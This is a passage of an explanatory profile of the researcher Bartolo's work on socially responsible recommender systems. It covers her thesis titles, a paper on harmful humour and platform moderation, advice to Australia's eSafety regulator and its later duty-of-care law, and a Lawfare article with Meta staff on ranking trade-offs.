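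Bad publicity also costs money. Sanderson said that journalists and social scientists had repeatedly exposed faults in search engines that the companies then worked to fix. Someone at a job search company had told him of a fear that the boss would face an embarrassing example at a shareholder meeting. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to respond to outside research like Bartolo's, especially when a single screenshot can show the fault. A home page that is slightly skewed every day for years is much less likely to alarm shareholders.

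Chan had named a change of business model as one solution, and public broadcasters already have a different model. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* starts from the BBC and endorses a proposal for a centre that would develop recommender systems without commercial goals. Its contributors think their ideas about cultural curation also matter for commercial platforms. A public broadcaster still has to keep its audience, but it can accept a small loss of viewing for a public purpose more easily than Twitch can.

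### The keynote and the three thesis titles

On 19 September 2023, Bartolo presented these questions to people who build recommender systems, in a keynote at NORMalize's *The First Workshop on the Normative Design and Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023). The workshop was held in Singapore alongside RecSys, a leading conference in the field. The organisers wanted designers to think about which norms and values suit each domain, such as whether a recipe service should favour healthy dishes, sustainable ones or both. In the morning, participants played different stakeholders and divided points among competing values. Bartolo spoke in the afternoon, and NORMalize described her topic as socio-technical solutions.

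dblp's *NORMalize@RecSys 2023*, a bibliographic listing of the proceedings, includes an entry by Bartolo called "What Does 'Good' Curation Look Like?", which is probably the keynote. Four of the nine other papers have "news" in their titles. One of the editors was Vrijenhoek, Helberger's co-author, so Bartolo was bringing the question of diversity's purpose back to a group that had worked on it mainly for journalism.

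According to her biography on the workshop's *Keynote* page, Bartolo was finalising a thesis titled "Algorithmic recommendation as repair work", with a subtitle about "a more just distribution of attention". The thesis aimed to develop normative frameworks for socially responsible recommendation, grounded in evidence, and Amazon and Twitch were still her cases.

The other two recorded titles both begin "You might like this, but at what cost?" The subtitle is "Considering the social responsibilities of digital platforms' recommender systems" in an undated QUT profile from her time as a candidate, which lists ADM+S among her research programs. It is "Conceptualising and operationalising socially responsible algorithmic recommendation" on the ADM+S page recording her completion in December 2023. Operationalising an idea means turning it into something people can measure or apply.

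If the candidate profile is the oldest, Bartolo moved from asking what responsibilities platforms have to defining them precisely enough to test. It is unclear from the titles where "repair work" fits in this sequence. She may have tried the phrase in 2023 and gone back to the earlier wording, or the title containing it may be the final one and ADM+S may have kept an older title on its page. A change of title also doesn't prove that her argument changed.

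"Repair" suggests a more demanding idea than the "cost" of the other two titles. A platform can limit costs by no longer recommending what does harm, but repair implies making up for a past loss, which fits the thesis's interest in historically under-represented creators. On the invented Twitch page, women made up 30% of streamers, so a proportional share was three places out of ten. An advocate of repair could argue for four or five, on the grounds that the ranking learned from years in which audiences had fewer chances to discover women. They would also have to say who decides when the repair is complete.

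## Online safety work, public writing and the years since the PhD

Bartolo's thesis dealt with cultural harms that are hard to prove because they build up slowly. In January 2023, she and two colleagues raised the same difficulty in the debate about online safety, using jokes as their example. In *Humour as an online safety issue*, published in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023) argue that some lawful jokes about historically marginalised groups are a risk that platforms should assess and reduce. Luke Troynar, like Bartolo, was at the DMRC.

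The authors call such jokes "legal but harmful", a category from a draft of Britain's Online Safety Bill. Their definition covers jokes that give members of these groups reason to doubt that others accept them as equals. On this view, a joke can be harmful even if the person who posted it meant no harm and nobody it targets was upset.

### Why platforms misjudge jokes

Irony usually means the opposite of what it literally says, so a post's words alone are a poor guide to its meaning. A filter that looks for slurs could delete a post that quotes a racist joke to ridicule it, and let through a video that mocks an accent without using a slur. Social media adds to the problem because users spread jokes to strangers who don't know who made them or why.

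Platforms' rules give moderators little help. The authors compared the policies of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. All four gave satire and parody special protection, but none properly defined either. Facebook's rules were the most detailed and forbade, for instance, mocking the victims of hate crimes. The other three mostly gave examples of open hatred, which left it unclear how they would treat a demeaning joke. The authors add that companies are reluctant to limit viral videos that use racist stereotypes, because those videos are profitable.

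Hate speech policies also tend to treat "race" as a single category, regardless of which groups have more power. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues cite an article on this point that Bartolo wrote alone in 2021 for the journal *Renewal*. She reconsidered platforms' hate speech policies in terms of substantive equality, which takes into account people's actual circumstances as well as whether a rule treats everyone identically.

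### Harm that accumulates

The authors want platforms' risk assessments to cover humour because they think demeaning jokes do harm through repetition. A single joke rarely meets the standard set by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who would restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others and, for speech, had in mind cases like incitement to violence. The authors compare the jokes to pollution, a comparison they borrow from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. Environmental law limits emissions that do their damage together and over time, even when nobody can trace the damage to one source.

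The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including some that come from lawful content. The law's examples concern health, security, elections and disinformation, and the authors argue that platforms could assess humour in the same way. Assessing a whole service suits their argument better than ruling on each post, since they don't think any one post causes the harm.

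Their main example is a group of popular TikTok videos that they see as a revival of "Yellow Peril", an old racist idea of Asians as a threat and a source of disease. In the videos, posted early in the Covid-19 pandemic as anti-Asian violence was increasing, mostly white users reacted with disgust or fear to parcels from China. TikTok neither changed its terms of service nor made a public statement about the stigma.

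The evidence for harm is indirect. The authors cite psychological studies in which humour of this kind made people more tolerant of discrimination, but they don't measure what the TikTok videos did, and the violence had other possible causes. They accept that causal links are hard to draw and argue that harm to society needs a different standard of evidence from harm to one person. That seems reasonable for deciding whether TikTok should look into a risk, but it is a weaker basis for restricting a particular person's video.

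### Remedies beyond removal

The paper uses two ideas from the feminist philosopher Linda Alcoff to judge whether a joke is likely to cause harm. "Positionality" refers to the social positions of the people speaking, listening and being joked about. "Discursive context" means the other statements and practices that surround a remark. The paper applies both ideas to the YouTubers Shane Dawson, who performed in blackface, and Jenna Marbles, who parodied the rapper Nicki Minaj. Both performers were white and drew on a form of mockery with a long racist history. They apologised in 2020, during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, but YouTube still had no specific rule against blackface.

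The authors therefore want platforms to write rules that define satire, parody and irony and say which stereotypes aren't allowed, as Facebook did when it banned blackface in 2020. They also want platforms to take power into account. As a precedent, they cite a Facebook project called "worst of the worst", which gave hate speech against Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people priority over hate speech against men or white people, though outsiders had no way to check how well it worked.

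A platform can respond to a harmful joke without deleting it. It could publish teaching material about humour, as some platforms did about Covid-19 misinformation. It could also label the post, rank it lower or switch off likes and sharing, all of which a House of Commons committee listed in 2022 as alternatives to removal. The paper also recommends that platforms audit their automated moderation, because research suggests that it can flag the wrong posts and fail the people who suffer most from abuse. It recommends consulting those people too, so that technology companies and politicians don't define harm for them.

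The authors have less faith in user controls. Unfollowing an account can protect one person, but it doesn't change what everyone else sees, and it leaves the work of avoiding abuse to the people who already face it.

### The danger to satire

Critics of "legal but harmful" rules fear that the rules will restrict legitimate satire, or that governments will use a term as loose as "societal harm" to control speech. Britain's provisions drew a strong backlash over free speech, and the government removed them from the bill.

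The authors reply that platforms already restrict lawful posts, often in a hurry after a scandal, so clearer rules would improve on current practice. They prefer the European approach, which sets out how to assess risk without prescribing which jokes are acceptable. They argue that any intervention should be proportionate, and that considering who holds power should protect jokes aimed at the powerful. They also count the wrongful removal of critical humour as a harm to society.

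Their hardest case is a 2018 newspaper cartoon by Mark Knight of the tennis player Serena Williams losing her temper at the US Open. They accept that it criticised a famous athlete's conduct, but they also find in it a racist caricature and the stereotype of the "angry black woman", and conclude that it is legal but harmful. Someone who defends the cartoon could accept both descriptions and give the criticism more weight, so Alcoff's ideas clarify the disagreement without settling it.

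The paper concedes that no single method will work and that moderators would have to judge case by case. They would then need to know who is making a joke, which is easy with a celebrity, but for most accounts they would have to guess at race or gender. An audit of Twitch would have to make similar guesses about streamers who don't use tags. Lower ranking only partly answers the free speech objection, because users may never learn of it and so can't appeal. The paper recognises that such measures are hard to audit and cites Rieder and Hofmann among those working on the problem.

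Facebook funded the research behind the article through a competitive grant to Matamoros-Fernández and Amy Johnson. The authors declared no competing interests. The grant is relevant because they judged Facebook's rules on humour the most comprehensive of the four, though they also criticised its lack of transparency.

Bartolo and Matamoros-Fernández also wrote an essay on "online harms" for Platform Governance Terminologies, a series from Yale Law School's Information Society Project. The humour article lists it as forthcoming and quotes its suggestion that people ask whether legal frameworks are always the best way to debate online harm, and where they reach their limits. It also cites the essay for the point that, when regulation is a prospect, people who fear state overreach have a reason to resist a broad definition of harm, whatever its merits.

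### Advice to Australia's online safety regulator

In December 2022, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, published a position statement titled *Recommender systems and algorithms*. In the acknowledgements, the regulator thanks eight named experts for sharing their insights, including Bartolo, Matamoros-Fernández and Burgess. The statement is the regulator's own, and the acknowledgements don't link any idea in it to a particular expert.

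eSafety asked platforms to publish information about the design choices, aims and results of their recommender systems, and preferred this to attempts to "break the black box". It wanted audits to continue over time, since the systems keep changing, and encouraged platforms to work with outside researchers. This is close to Bartolo's own approach, but Rieder and Hofmann had argued for much the same thing in 2020, so the likeness is not evidence of her influence.

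The regulator also wanted platforms to consider qualities such as authority and diversity, as well as engagement, when recommending content, and to open their choice of authoritative sources to public scrutiny. It said human reviewers should check posts that are spreading unusually fast. Small obstacles to sharing can also help. When Twitter prompted people to read an article before sharing it, 40% more of them did so. eSafety asked platforms to let users opt out of some types of content and choose other feeds, such as one that shows the newest posts first. But it warned that demoting sexually explicit material can also hide sexual health information, and that user controls do less to address harm to society than harm to individuals.

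The Basic Online Safety Expectations, which set out what the Australian government expects of online services, didn't mention recommender systems in 2022. They now do, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), and the regulator can require platforms to report on how they comply. Enforceable industry codes add duties for search engines and require some services to offer tools that limit certain material. On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a bill that creates a broader digital duty of care. Jacqueline So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) reports that platforms will have to let users turn algorithms off, and that the bill includes a right to sue over harm and penalties of 5% of global revenue. Users could have their feeds open with posts from accounts they follow every time they sign in, according to GeekRadar's *Australia's online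 safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), and the communications minister has announced a 12-month transition. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists risk assessments and data access schemes among the bill's main provisions.

Data access could help researchers like Bartolo, who have had to record platforms' outputs from outside. She and her co-authors saw a weakness in user controls that also applies to the option to turn algorithms off. If a tenth of users choose it, the rest can still be recommended a demeaning joke, and the people it targets still have to live among them. Many users may not use the option. The eSafety Commissioner cites a British survey in which only 26% of users had ever used content controls, and research in which people found newest-first feeds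 less engaging and often went back to ranked ones. More people may stay with unranked feeds if the setting remains in place each time they sign in.

### Writing with Meta staff

Ten days after her keynote in Singapore, Bartolo and three employees of Meta, Instagram's parent company, published *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security. They dispute the common assumption that social media companies rank posts only to increase engagement. They argue that companies combine several methods, each with its own drawbacks, and that critics should say which method they object to.

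Clicks, likes and other engagement are direct evidence of interest, but ranking by them favours creators who are already popular and can reward sensational posts. Surveys can correct for this. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and Instagram found that people often clicked on clickbait and then said it wasn't worthwhile. But few people answer surveys, so a platform has to guess which other users would agree with them. Ranking by topic can give unknown creators an audience, though it may keep showing baby videos to parents who have lost interest. Human editors can bring judgement, but hiring enough of them is hard, and people disagree about what good curation is.

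The article's discussion of that last difficulty covers matters Bartolo had already studied. According to the article, YouTube ranks official news channels higher in news searches, which causes problems when those channels spread misinformation. People also disagree about whose voices a platform should promote on contested social issues, and in the article's account, human curators wouldn't end that disagreement because it is political.

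The description of the methods is more convincing than the claim about companies' motives, which rests largely on the authors' own experience of working in and studying large platforms. The authors don't publish the weight that Instagram gives to engagement, surveys or anything else, so a reader can't tell how much the signals other than engagement change the ranking. Instagram's assurance that it doesn't aim to keep people on the app for as long as possible is also hard to check from outside. eSafety had been less trusting in 2022, writing that services funded by advertising have an incentive to increase engagement.

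According to its disclosure, the article grew out of a session the authors hosted in 2023 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Instagram's team wrote the section about Instagram, and the four authors contributed equally to the rest. Bartolo therefore shares responsibility for the general argument about trade-offs, but not for Instagram's account of itself. Nobody was paid for the collaboration. Meta gives Lawfare financial support, but the article went through the outlet's standard submission process.

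Bartolo also shares an author page at the business magazine *Fast Company Middle East* with Dominique Carlon and Noah Giansiracusa. The page describes Carlon as a QUT scholar who researches how people relate to bots, and Giansiracusa as a mathematician at Bentley University who wrote a book on algorithms and fake news.

### Position since December 2023

The sources consulted document no role for Bartolo after she completed her PhD in December 2023. ADM+S lists no later job. Her profiles at QUT, Internet Policy Review and Lawfare still list her as a PhD candidate, so they evidently predate her completion and can't show where she works now. Fast Company describes her as being at QUT, but the description is undated.

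Her latest dated article in these sources is the Lawfare piece of 29 September 2023. She may have published more since, or moved into work that doesn't lead to publications under her name.
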